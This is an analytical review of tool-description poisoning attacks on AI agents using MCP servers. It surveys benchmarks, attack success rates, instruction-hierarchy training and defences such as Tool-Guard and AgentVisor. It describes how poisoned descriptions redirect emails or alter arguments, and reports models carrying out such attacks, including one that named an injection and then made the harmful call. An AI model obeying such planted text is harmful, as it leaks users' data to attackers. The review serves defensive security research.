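Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to abandon its refusals once it had tools, a difference that a chat test would have missed. Command R's low figure is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also rarely used tools for harmless requests.

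Safety reminders reduced the divergence in every model but didn't eliminate it in any. The reduction was nearly complete for Gemma and very small for Mistral. Xie and colleagues' self-check instruction similarly helped some pairs and left others vulnerable.

However, the chat version of a request never mentions a tool, while the other versions explicitly ask for a particular one, so part of the divergence could come from the wording. A technical request to run a named function may sound less harmful. The models are also small or fairly old compared with those in current commercial agents. And in this experiment the user asks for the harm, whereas in a tool-poisoning attack the user is innocent and the request comes from text written by someone else. The results make Xie and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it on the same problem.

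Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. Each layer of a model adds to a long list of numbers that holds the model's intermediate results. The researchers averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". The refusal signal is a single number that measures how far a new prompt's list points in that direction.

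With tools available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, a weak signal predicted unsafe calls. When an unsafe run and a safe run were picked at random, the unsafe one had the weaker signal 76 to 86 percent of the time. Resetting the signal to its level in chat prevented 13 to 90 percent of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools. Stronger interventions almost eliminated unsafe calls but also blocked legitimate tool use or damaged the model's output. A developer might use the signal to flag likely unsafe calls, but adjusting it is too blunt a way to prevent them.

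A model can refuse and act in the same turn. In another set of tests on open-weight models, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6 percent of the harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal. The user may then read that the model can't help, while the client, which acts only on the call, runs the tool anyway. A client developer could detect this contradiction and block the call, but that wouldn't stop the other two thirds of the harmful calls.

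*Before Retrieval Begins* also includes a small experiment on whether more training would help. The researchers trained models further on plain written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, then tested them on different harmful requests. In three combinations of model and training method, the models made fewer harmful calls and still handled the harmless requests in the test. With Llama-3.2-3B, harmful calls also fell, but so did legitimate ones, to 80.7 percent. The paper presents this as a pilot with a single training run for each combination, so another run could give a different result.

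Xie and colleagues' tests don't show how current models behave either. Their second round ended before the release of models such as Claude Opus 5.5, and a new generation of models can quickly make an older result outdated, as when the attack success rate in Cline fell from 1.0 to 0.0.

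## Benchmarks that put the attack in the tool description

Xie and colleagues ran their first tests by hand, which is too slow to repeat for every new release. A benchmark is easier to repeat because it has fixed test cases and automatic scoring. Most benchmarks replace the commercial client with a simple test program, so they measure models better than they measure products.

### What the 2024 benchmarks held fixed

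Two benchmarks from 2024 became the usual tests of prompt injection against agents. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, has 1,054 cases in which a simulated tool returns text containing a hostile instruction, for example in a user review. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, has 97 tasks and 76 tools in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office settings. Its agent works through several steps, and the setting changes as it acts.

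In both benchmarks, the hostile text arrives in a tool's output. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither was designed to test hostile descriptions. To study such descriptions on AgentDojo, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to write their own for *Think Twice Before You Act*. In the notation used earlier, the 2024 benchmarks vary the return *r(t)* and keep the tool descriptions *D* honest. That was reasonable at the time, since both appeared months before MCP, when developers wrote most of their tool definitions themselves.

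A test built this way misses every attack that works without the agent calling the attacker's tool. It can also overrate a defence, because a filter that inspects only tool returns could get a perfect score and do nothing about a poisoned description. Shi and colleagues tried five existing defences against poisoned descriptions, including a filter for irrelevant tools and a warning in the system prompt. Each helped somewhat, but the attack success rate stayed fairly high.

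### MCPTox

MCPTox, released in August 2025, moved the attack into the tool description. Wang and colleagues took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. For each test case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's list, gave the model a harmless request, and recorded the resulting tool call without running it.

The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497. Other sources, including the Substack article *The Model Context Problem* (2026), give 1,312. All three kinds of attack cause harm through a legitimate tool. In the first, the user asks for something the poisoned tool supposedly does, and the tool's description directs the model to a sensitive tool instead. In the second, the description sets a false rule that applies when the user asks for something else. In the third, the description doesn't affect which tool the model chooses but changes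 an argument, such as the recipient of an email.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 20 settings. The attacks' average success rate was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed an argument worked best, at 46.7 percent on average.

The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3 percent of cases. When attacks failed, the models had usually ignored the hostile text, but in 18.9 percent of the failures the model called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers counted this as a failure because it isn't stealthy. The attacker's server would still have received a call, so the success rate understates how often the text influenced the model.

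Wang and colleagues also moved InjecAgent's hostile instructions into tool descriptions. On the small model Qwen3-8B, these attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with reasoning and never without it, compared with 41.8 percent and 14.0 percent for MCPTox's own cases. They suggest that an instruction in a tool's output stands out because it is the latest text in the prompt, while in a description it is one line among many, with no indication of when to act on it. That may be true of Qwen3-8B, but later results on stronger models suggest the opposite.

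### MCP Security Bench

Those results come from *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers every stage of a tool call and runs real tools. During planning, the attacker uses a lookalike tool name, a description that oversells the tool, or an instruction in the description. During the call, the attacker's tool asks for an argument it doesn't need. Afterwards, the attacker's tool may return a message that impersonates the user, reports a false error or sends the agent to another tool, or a legitimate tool may fetch poisoned data. MSB tests five of these attacks alone and seven combinations, for 12 types in total.

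The benchmark combines 65 user tasks, six attacker goals and 405 attack tools into 2,000 attack instances. The attack tools are altered copies of legitimate ones, and the benchmark also includes 304 legitimate tools. The test program scores an attack by checking the agent's workspace, for instance to see whether a file has changed.

Across ten models, the average success rate was 40.35 percent. (The paper's introduction mentions a peak of 75.83 percent, but the highest average for any model in the results is 60.94.) The averages hide large differences in where each model is weak. Here are the rates for seven of the ten:

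| Model | Instruction in description | Unneeded argument | Return posing as the user | Average of 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 0.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 93.8% | 46.9% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 7.5% | 30.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 82.5% | 68.6% | 47.2% |
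| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 98.8% | 63.9% | 46.6% |

GPT-5 is nearly immune to attacks in tool returns but among the most vulnerable to attacks in tool descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini is the worst of the seven models on returns and among the best on descriptions. The agent had honest tools available only in the description test, but that difference probably does not explain all of GPT-5's gap of nearly 50 points. Its resistance to returns that claim to come from the user did not carry over to descriptions.

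The instruction in the description was a bare command, much like InjecAgent's. It again had almost no effect on Qwen3 8B, but it worked about half the time or more on three of the stronger models. The near-zero result in MCPTox is therefore probably due more to the model tested than to the position of the text.

The unneeded argument had the highest average, 76.5 percent. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, the argument is only the name of the language model, which most users wouldn't mind revealing. The figure therefore measures how readily models fill in arguments more than how much harm follows.

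Zhang and colleagues also propose a single score, net resilient performance (NRP). It combines the attack success rate (ASR) with performance under attack (PUA), the share of user tasks the agent completes while under attack:

```
NRP = PUA × (1 - ASR)

GPT-5:          0.843 × (1 - 0.372) = 0.530
Llama 3.1 8B:   0.341 × (1 - 0.197) = 0.274
```

If the two rates were independent, NRP would be the share of runs in which the agent finished the user's task and the attack failed, but they probably aren't. If GPT-5's two rates cover the same runs, its true share could be anywhere from 47 to 63 percent.

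In NRP, a high task completion rate can also offset a high attack success rate. GPT-5 ranks first although more than a third of the attacks on it succeeded. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded about half as often, but it ranks far lower because it finished so few tasks. Somebody choosing a model for an agent with access to a bank account should look at the two rates separately. The score is more useful for judging defences. Zhang and colleagues tested one that blocks calls a trained classifier flags as risky. It cut the average attack success rate from 40.4 to 28.7 percent, but completed tasks also fell from 56.5 to 48.9 percent, so NRP rose by only about one point.

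### Are more capable models easier to poison?

Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both conclude that more capable models tend to be more susceptible. They reason that tool poisoning exploits a model's skill at following instructions, so a more capable model will carry out the attacker's instructions better. If this held for all models, every improvement in models would make poisoned tools more dangerous.

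MCPTox offers mixed evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues base the claim mainly on Alibaba's Qwen3 family, where switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 points at every size. The rate did not rise steadily with size. With reasoning on, it was 41.8 percent for the 8-billion-parameter model, 27.1 for 14 billion, 58.5 for 32 billion and 50.6 for 235 billion. (The largest uses only 22 billion parameters at a time, so it isn't clear where it belongs in the order.) The evidence is weaker across model families. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models tested, had a slightly below-average rate of 34.3 percent.

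MCP Security Bench gives stronger support, with a correlation of about 0.8 between completed tasks and successful attacks across its ten models. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because a model that often fails to call any tool will neither finish the task nor carry out the attack. GPT-5 is again the exception. It completed 84 percent of tasks but had a below-average attack success rate.

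*When the Manual Lies* (2026), another benchmark of poisoned descriptions, reports the highest attack success rates. The five most capable of its eight models carried out the attack in over 89 percent of cases, and GPT-4o did so in nearly all. The paper notes that weaker models such as Qwen3 32B sometimes escaped because they couldn't follow the attack's several steps. Such models will lose this protection as they get better at following multi-step instructions.

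The best test of the claim on recent models is by Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. The two researchers work at Dynatrace, a software company. In July 2026 they ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, each through 12 software frameworks, and let the tools run. The overall success rate was 22.9 percent, with a range from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon's Nova Pro. Some pairs from the same developer bear directly on the question:

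| Comparison | Smaller or older model | Larger or newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, by generation | Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% | Sonnet 5: 1.9% |
| Mistral, by generation | Large 2: 21.6% | Large 3: 43.7% |
| Mistral, by size | Ministral 3 14B: 34.3% | Large 3: 43.7% |
| Llama 4, by size | Scout: 28.1% | Maverick: 44.1% |
| Claude 4.5, by size | Haiku: 12.5% | Sonnet: 14.5% |

The larger model did worse in all three size comparisons, though only slightly in Claude's case. Results for Claude and Mistral moved in opposite directions across generations. The claim about capability still holds for Mistral's models in 2026 but is clearly wrong for Anthropic's.

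A likely explanation is that an attack succeeds only if the model can carry it out and doesn't refuse. More capable models are better able to carry it out, and without specific training nothing stops them from complying. The refusal rates fit this explanation. Every model in MCPTox refused less than 3 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. Shaikh and Montaruli also think the developers' safety work is the main cause, though they could observe only the results of the training.

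A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in ten runs, and in four of them it described the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call.

The low rates may also understate how vulnerable the newer models are. The scenarios come from published attacks, which a model may have seen in training, and the researchers didn't adapt them to the models that resisted. A provider-side content filter stopped 68 of Claude Fable 5's runs before the model could answer, and the researchers excluded these from its rate. They also didn't measure whether each model could do the tasks without an attack. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B scored only about 4 percent, possibly because they called few tools.

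### Frameworks and finished clients

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 12 frameworks, which are libraries such as LangChain that developers use to build agents, to find out whether the code around the model offers any protection. One of the 12 was OpenAI's plain interface, included for comparison. Nine of them had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent, which is no more variation than chance would produce.

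The other three differed by accident. Pydantic AI does not allow two tools to be registered under the same name, which blocked 14 of the scenarios. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Attacks succeeded more often in smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code. The researchers read the source code of all 12 and found no check on tool descriptions.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a similar result from another study, in which the code around the model explained only 0.5 percent of the variance. Both findings seem to conflict with the ASSET Research Group's tests, in which GPT-5.4 leaked private files almost every time in two coding clients and never in Claude Code.

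But ASSET tested finished products, which have their own system prompts, approval rules and other safety controls, while a bare framework has almost nothing that could stop an attack. Averages over many models can also hide differences between frameworks. For individual models, Shaikh and Montaruli found a median gap of 10 points between the best and worst of the nine similar frameworks, and the gap reached 36.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Developers should expect little protection from a framework by default, but users can infer very little from these results about whether Cursor or Claude Code is safer.

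The Hacker News notes that each of ASSET's rates applies only to the setup tested, and that the attack works only if the agent can already read the targeted files. ASSET's average for split requests covers only models that the group called directly, not models running in a coding client.

### A defence that separates the tools

Scanning tool descriptions before the model reads them takes little compute, but Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern-matching scanner rejected only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned another tool by name.

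Shi and colleagues tried something else, which they call isolated planning. Their system, Tool-Guard, accepts that some descriptions may be poisoned and tries to keep them away from the tools they are aimed at. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer money between two accounts after an identity check, and the description of an unrelated backup tool tells the model to email the account details to a stranger. Tool-Guard handles the request like this:

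1. All tools start on one list. The model reads their descriptions and proposes a call, in this case the email.
2. Before the call runs, a language model makes two checks. One asks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far. The other asks whether the arguments come from the request or from earlier tool results. Neither check includes the tool descriptions.
3. The email fails, so Tool-Guard doesn't send it. It moves the email tool to a second list, for tools that others may have influenced.
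4. The model plans again, once with each list. With only the email tool in view, it no longer sees the poisoned text and should answer that no tool is suitable. With the other tools in view, it can't send email, so it proposes the identity check, which passes and runs.

The email tool stays available, so the model can still choose it from the second list if the user later asks for a message to a colleague.

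The separation serves more to keep the agent useful than to stop attacks. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues kept the checks but removed the separate lists. The attack success rate stayed at 2.1 percent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 72.2 to 55.7 percent without an attack and from 58.8 to 26.8 percent under attack. Blocking a bad call isn't enough to get the user's task done if the poisoned text is still in the prompt when the model tries again.

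On AgentDojo with poisoned descriptions, the attack succeeded in 10.3 percent of tasks with GPT-4o-mini and in none when the Tool-Guard defence was added. Over five runs on each of three models, the average success rate with Tool-Guard was between 0.4 and 1.5 percent. The researchers also tested two programs that repeatedly rewrote the descriptions to get past the checks. The more effective one raised the success rate to 15.5 percent without Tool-Guard and 2.1 percent with it.

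These results are good, but the attack success rate was low to begin with. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so 10.3 percent means ten successful attacks, and zero successes in 97 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also older.

The defence is also slow. It used about 1.4 times as many tokens as an undefended agent and took about 3.7 times as long. The average banking task went from 4 seconds to nearly 15, which may be acceptable for a bank transfer but would be irritating in a coding agent that makes dozens of calls.

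An attacker who also controls a tool's return might do better. The second check accepts a value that appeared in an earlier tool result, so a malicious return could supply an account number that passes the check. Shi and colleagues' adaptive attacks changed only the descriptions. Xie and colleagues had more success with two channels than with one, as did ASSET, so a two-channel attack on Tool-Guard is the obvious next test.

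### Why the rates can't be compared

It is tempting to line up the headline figures, 72.8 percent in 2025 and 22.9 percent in 2026, and conclude that agents have become safer. But the first is the worst model's rate in MCPTox, and the second is an average over 18 other models in a different test. The results for one model, GPT-4o-mini, show how much depends on the test:

| Test | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Rate |
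|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox | One added tool description | The model writes a harmful call to an honest tool | 61.8% |
| MCP Security Bench, all 12 types | Names, descriptions, arguments and returns | The attacker's goal shows up in the workspace | 58.6% |
| AgentDojo, as altered by Shi and colleagues | About 40% of the descriptions | The attacker's action appears in the agent's plan | 10.3% |
| MCP Security Bench, instruction in description only | One kind of tool description | The attacker's goal shows up in the workspace | 2.6% |

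Three of these tests place the attack only in tool descriptions, and their rates range from 2.6 to 61.8 percent. The rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary even more, from 3.6 percent in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests to 70.9 percent in MCPTox.

The definition of success can change a rate even when the runs are the same. Shaikh and Montaruli counted 2,113 successes in 9,215 valid runs. In 742 of these, the attacker's server received a request, and in 255 it received the secret:

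```
harmful call made:           2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9%
attacker's server reached:     742 / 9,215 =  8.1%
secret received:               255 / 9,215 =  2.8%
```

Despite the lower figures, a real attacker would have received the data in most of the remaining attacks. In those runs, the model called the malicious server's dummy tool, which recorded the call but sent nothing onwards.

The reported attack success rate also depends on the denominator. MCPTox divides by valid outputs only. If a model attempts 100 cases, gives 40 unreadable answers and follows the attacker's instructions in 30, MCPTox reports 50 percent, while a test that counts every attempt reports 30 percent. An overall average also depends on the mix of attacks. MCP Security Bench gives each of its 12 attack types equal weight, whereas 26 of Shaikh and Montaruli's 45 scenarios put the attack in the tool description.

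Sometimes the scoring is wrong. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier test of poisoned tool text on four small models. Their scoring program could record an attack as successful only if the tool text had been poisoned, so the same harmless behaviour counted as safe in one condition and as an attack in the other. When they rescored the runs without using whether the text was poisoned, 58 apparent attacks turned out to be ordinary completed tasks, leaving three real leaks and one unauthorised forwarding. The test was also much smaller than it looked, because the 10,200 runs repeated only 180 different requests, with identical output each time.

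Comparisons within one benchmark are safer because every attack is scored the same way. In three benchmarks, the most successful kind of attack involved the arguments of a tool call. Changing an argument was the most successful of the three kinds of attack in MCPTox, and asking for an unneeded argument ranked first among the 12 types in MCP Security Bench. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the class they call parameter binding had the highest rate, 51.9 percent, though it contains only one scenario. A client that checks which tool the model calls, but not what the model puts in the arguments, would miss many of these attacks.

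## Instruction hierarchy: how model training and safety tests treat tool text

In MCP Security Bench, GPT-5 almost never followed a command in a tool return disguised as a user message, but it followed commands in tool descriptions about half the time. The difference may come from the instruction hierarchy OpenAI trains its models on, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. When two instructions conflict, the model learns to follow the one from the higher-ranked source. Tool returns rank lowest, but tool definitions have no rank of their own. They usually appear in the system or developer part of the prompt, where text ranks high even if a third party wrote it.

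### The 2024 version

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the language models of the time to an operating system that ran every program with full privileges. To fix this, they ranked system messages first, user messages second, the model's own output third and tool outputs last.

A model should still follow a low-ranked instruction if it fits the developer's purpose. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars and a customer asks it to answer in Spanish, the model should do so. If the customer tells it to sell a car for one dollar, the model should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue.

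The researchers created training examples with compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as it would the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

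For tool text, the researchers used only the second kind of training example, which teaches a model to ignore instructions. They trained another model by trial and error to write misleading instructions and inserted these into search results. GPT-3.5 Turbo then learned to give the answer it would have given without them. The researchers assumed that a model should ignore every instruction it meets while browsing or using tools. This assumption is too strict for real agents, because an MCP server is supposed to describe an error so that the model can correct its call. The researchers named the assumption as something to refine.

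Training raised resistance by up to 63 percent on the main tests, and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including instructions returned by tools other than a browser. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Writing the ranking into the system prompt instead of training on it protected the model much less. This suggests that written rules like the ones on MCP servers in Cline's prompt may offer weak protection, although the model tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, is now very old.

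Wallace and colleagues write that the system message contains the available tools and "can only be provided by the application developer". That was a fair description of most applications in April 2024, seven months before MCP was released.

### Tool text in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction one of these levels, from highest to lowest:

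| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the spec |
| System | OpenAI, through the spec or a system message |
| Developer | Developer messages, and defaults in the spec |
| User | User messages, and defaults in the spec |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool messages, the model's own messages, and quoted or untrusted text in any message |

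Thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the 2024 edition's order of authority as platform, developer, user and tool. Tool text ranked last in that edition and now has no rank. The model may still act on tool output if a party with authority instructs it to, as when a user asks an agent to work through the to-do list in an email.

OpenAI updated the spec again in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes on conversations with teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's limits, along with small edits. None of the listed changes concerns tools or the ranking.

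The levels don't include tool definitions, but two other passages suggest that a sentence in a tool description has at least the developer's authority, which is more than the user has. A system or developer message lists the available tools with their documentation, and each instruction has the authority of the message that contains it.

A tool definition might count as quoted text, which has no authority. The 2024 edition treated anything in JSON, YAML or XML as quoted, and developers send tool definitions as JSON. But in the prompt that OpenAI's software builds for gpt-oss, the tool's description is a comment in plain English, which doesn't look like a quotation.

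Treating every tool description as quoted text with no authority would also go too far, because the model needs the instructions in honest ones. A more useful rule would let a description govern the use of its own tool and nothing else.

The spec does allow one group of outside authors, people who build custom versions of ChatGPT, to count as developers. That makes sense because a user who opens such a version has chosen that author's assistant as a whole. An MCP server adds a few tools to an assistant that somebody else built, so giving its author the same authority is harder to justify.

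In March 2026, OpenAI explained the ranking again and named itself, developers and users as sources of instructions. The compliance tests it published that month are short conversations of system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages. A test of a hostile tool definition in this format would probably have to put the definition in a message that the spec tells the model to trust.

### Following the ranking to the letter

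Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, reduce the hierarchy to a short procedure. It starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. With *K(i)* for the set of responses that role *i* permits, and *F(i)* for the set still allowed after that role:

```
F(i) = F(i-1) ∩ K(i)    if any response is in both
F(i) = F(i-1)           otherwise
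```

The second line means that the model ignores an instruction it can't combine with those above it.

In an experiment by Invariant Labs, a malicious server supplied a false rule about where emails should go. If that rule arrived in a tool return, it would conflict with the user's request, because the request permits an email only to a colleague and the rule permits one only to the attacker. The model would follow the user's instruction and ignore the rule.

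Now suppose the same rule is in a tool description inside the developer message. The procedure reaches the rule before the user's request, so only emails to the attacker remain allowed. The model then drops the user's request because it conflicts with the rule.

A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would therefore carry out the attack. Cursor's agent carried it out in the original experiment. Hierarchy training may not have caused that, but following the hierarchy more strictly wouldn't have prevented it.

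The developer might have written a rule against this, such as one allowing emails only to people the user has named. Both rules would have the same rank. Guo and colleagues instructed a monitoring model to settle such ties in favour of the later rule. The gpt-oss format puts tool definitions after the developer's instructions, so the stranger's rule would win under this tie-break. Anthropic's software puts the definitions first, so the developer's rule would win. The Model Spec's tie-break concerns later messages, so it does not settle a conflict within one message.

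### Training results from 2026

Guo and colleagues also trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the ranking using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. An attacker model fills the slot, tries its message on the model in training and revises it. A small program then checks whether the response follows the high-ranked instruction. Some tasks contain requests that look forbidden but are allowed, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

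The table gives the share of cases in which the model resisted:

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| System message against user message | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user message | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |

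The perfect score on the internal test is limited evidence of robustness, because the test uses fixed attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against the finished model, its success rate kept climbing. They also paid people to attack the models by hand, who succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the model's training, 11.7 percent after it, and 7.1 percent when a second copy of the model checked each answer. The training made the model slightly worse at ordinary conversation, where its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66 percent of the time instead of 71.

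The last row of the table is the most relevant to tool definitions because it covers conflicts between two trusted parts of the prompt, and it is the only row that shows no improvement. But the test covers conflicting instructions in general, so it is only weak evidence about tool definitions.

A more direct limit of the training method is that the attack always sits in a lower-ranked message, because the instruction that should win has to be specified in advance for the checking program. Guo and colleagues, summarising the 2024 proposal, list tool definitions among the contents of the system message. A poisoned definition there would be one of the instructions the model is rewarded for following, so the training might make the model more likely to obey it. This would fit GPT-5's scores in MCP Security Bench, but the results don't include a test of this explanation.

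*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a similar ranking with five levels. The model provider's rules are at the top, followed by the developer's system prompt, the settings for each user, user messages, and finally data and tool outputs. This ranking also has no separate level for tool definitions.

### Anthropic and Google

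He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, sorted the message formats of the three large providers into common ranks:

| Rank | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the user | System and developer messages | System instructions | System instruction |
| User | User messages | Ordinary content of user messages | User input |
| Tool | Tool messages or function outputs | Tool-result blocks inside user messages | Function results |

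The table shows where each kind of text goes, but the three companies may not all resolve conflicts by the same rule. He et al. describe Anthropic's ranking for Claude as explicitly "non-strict". For Google, they give only the message format.

A loose ranking may help with poisoned definitions, even though it sounds like the weaker protection. If rank is only one consideration, a model can treat an odd sentence in its own system prompt as suspicious. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to follow poisoned descriptions in many of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. Anthropic's software puts definitions in the system prompt, so a high position evidently doesn't force that model to comply.

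### What system cards measure

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's cards contain detailed figures on prompt injection, but each figure applies to one channel and one set of safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports attacks on a browser agent by an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The technology site VentureBeat takes its numbers for Opus 4.6 from the February 2026 system card.

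| Model and setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model thus ranges from no successful attacks to a majority of them. The two figures for the graphical interface also show that the successes cluster. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, ten attempts would already be enough to reach a higher rate than the one measured after 200:

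```
1 - (1 - 0.178)^10 = 0.86
```

Attempts must therefore almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A buyer who sees only the average can't tell which kind of scenario their application resembles.

Later models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reports that, in its tests of agents, Opus 5 (July 2026) improved most on prompt injection, with gains in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5's browser agent worked in 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5.

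Zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. The Decoder also says the near-immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, so another company's client may be less resistant.

In the browser tests, the attack is in content the agent comes across, such as hidden text on a page. That content belongs to the contextual part of the prompt, which every hierarchy ranks lowest. The results therefore don't show how an agent would handle a hostile sentence in an MCP server's tool description.

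In one of its system cards, Anthropic groups the prompt-injection tests under tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. These headings don't show whether any individual case has a poisoned tool definition, since even a test of tool use can put the attack in what the tools return, as InjecAgent and AgentDojo do. A separate figure for poisoned definitions would make this clear and let client developers compare models on the risk of letting users add servers.

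### AgentVisor and the trusted system prompt

Defences outside the model often assume that the system prompt is safe. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption formally, which makes it easy to see where a tool definition would fit. Its system treats the agent as untrusted and has a second model, the visor, inspect every tool call before it runs.

The visor checks whether the assistant's role permits the tool, whether the purpose of the call follows from the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request to forward it, the agent may propose forwarding the email, but that call fails the second check. The visor then sends the agent the reason for the failure, and the agent can propose one alternative.

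To protect the visor from the same attack, Ying and colleagues never give it the web pages or emails that the agent has read. Its input is the system prompt, the user's request, the proposed call and a short record of earlier steps.

The overall attack success rate fell to 0.65 percent, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. In tests of indirect injection on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate of the most effective style of attack dropped from 45.1 to 0.7 percent. The other six styles had succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of cases even without a defence, so most of the evidence comes from one style. With the defence, tasks without an attack took about 1.4 times as long.

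In the notation used earlier, with *H* for the record of previous steps, the agent's first proposal and its corrected one are:

```
first proposal:   call  = agent(S, U, H, C)
after rejection:  call' = agent(S, U, H', E)
```

*H'* is the record without the raw tool returns, and *E* is the visor's explanation. The second line omits the contextual part *C*. If the attacker's text was in a web page, the agent now plans without it.

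Ying and colleagues assume that the system prompt *S* is trustworthy and that the attacker can change neither it nor the tools. Their formal model represents tools only as function names with arguments and has no term for a tool description or the person who wrote it. A working agent still needs descriptions, and they would most naturally go into *S*, because *S* = *G* + *D*. Tool descriptions written by a stranger would then count as trusted by definition.

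The outcome depends on which part of the prompt the visor receives. If it receives all of *S*, the poisoned description becomes part of the policy it is supposed to enforce. If it receives only the general instructions *G*, which don't include the poisoned text, it may well stop the harmful call, because the user didn't ask for it. Tool-Guard, the defence by Shi and colleagues, leaves the descriptions out of its checks for this reason.

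The correction step is a problem in both versions because *S*, including the poisoned description, is still in the agent's context when it tries again, and AgentVisor runs the second call without another check. Ying and colleagues tested two and three rounds of correction but settled on one, because a second round raised the share of completed tasks by little more than one point and took 45 percent longer. But in those tests the first correction had already removed the attacker's text. With a poisoned definition, the extra check might be worth the time.

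This criticism concerns attacks that AgentVisor wasn't designed to stop. Users could still overlook this limit, because the paper promises protection against "direct and indirect prompt injection" and a poisoned tool description is a form of indirect injection.

### Whether one fix can serve every client

A good argument for working on the model first is that a better model protects every client that runs it, including those whose developers never thought about the problem, while a scanner added to one client protects only that product's users. Cline's users benefited this way when newer Claude models resisted Xie and colleagues' attack in an unchanged release of Cline.

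Most client developers also can't do hierarchy training themselves. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) rules it out for chatbots built on a rented model, because it requires access to the model's internals. These developers can write a rule into the prompt instead, but Wallace and colleagues found that much less effective than training.

A model can rank text only by the label the client gives it. He et al. looked at how coding agents load AGENTS.md, a file of instructions that comes with a software project. Codex presents it at the user's rank, while Kimi and OpenCode place it above the user. Even a model that follows its training perfectly would therefore treat the same text differently depending on the client. Short descriptions of installed skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks, also rank above the user and closely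 resemble tool descriptions.

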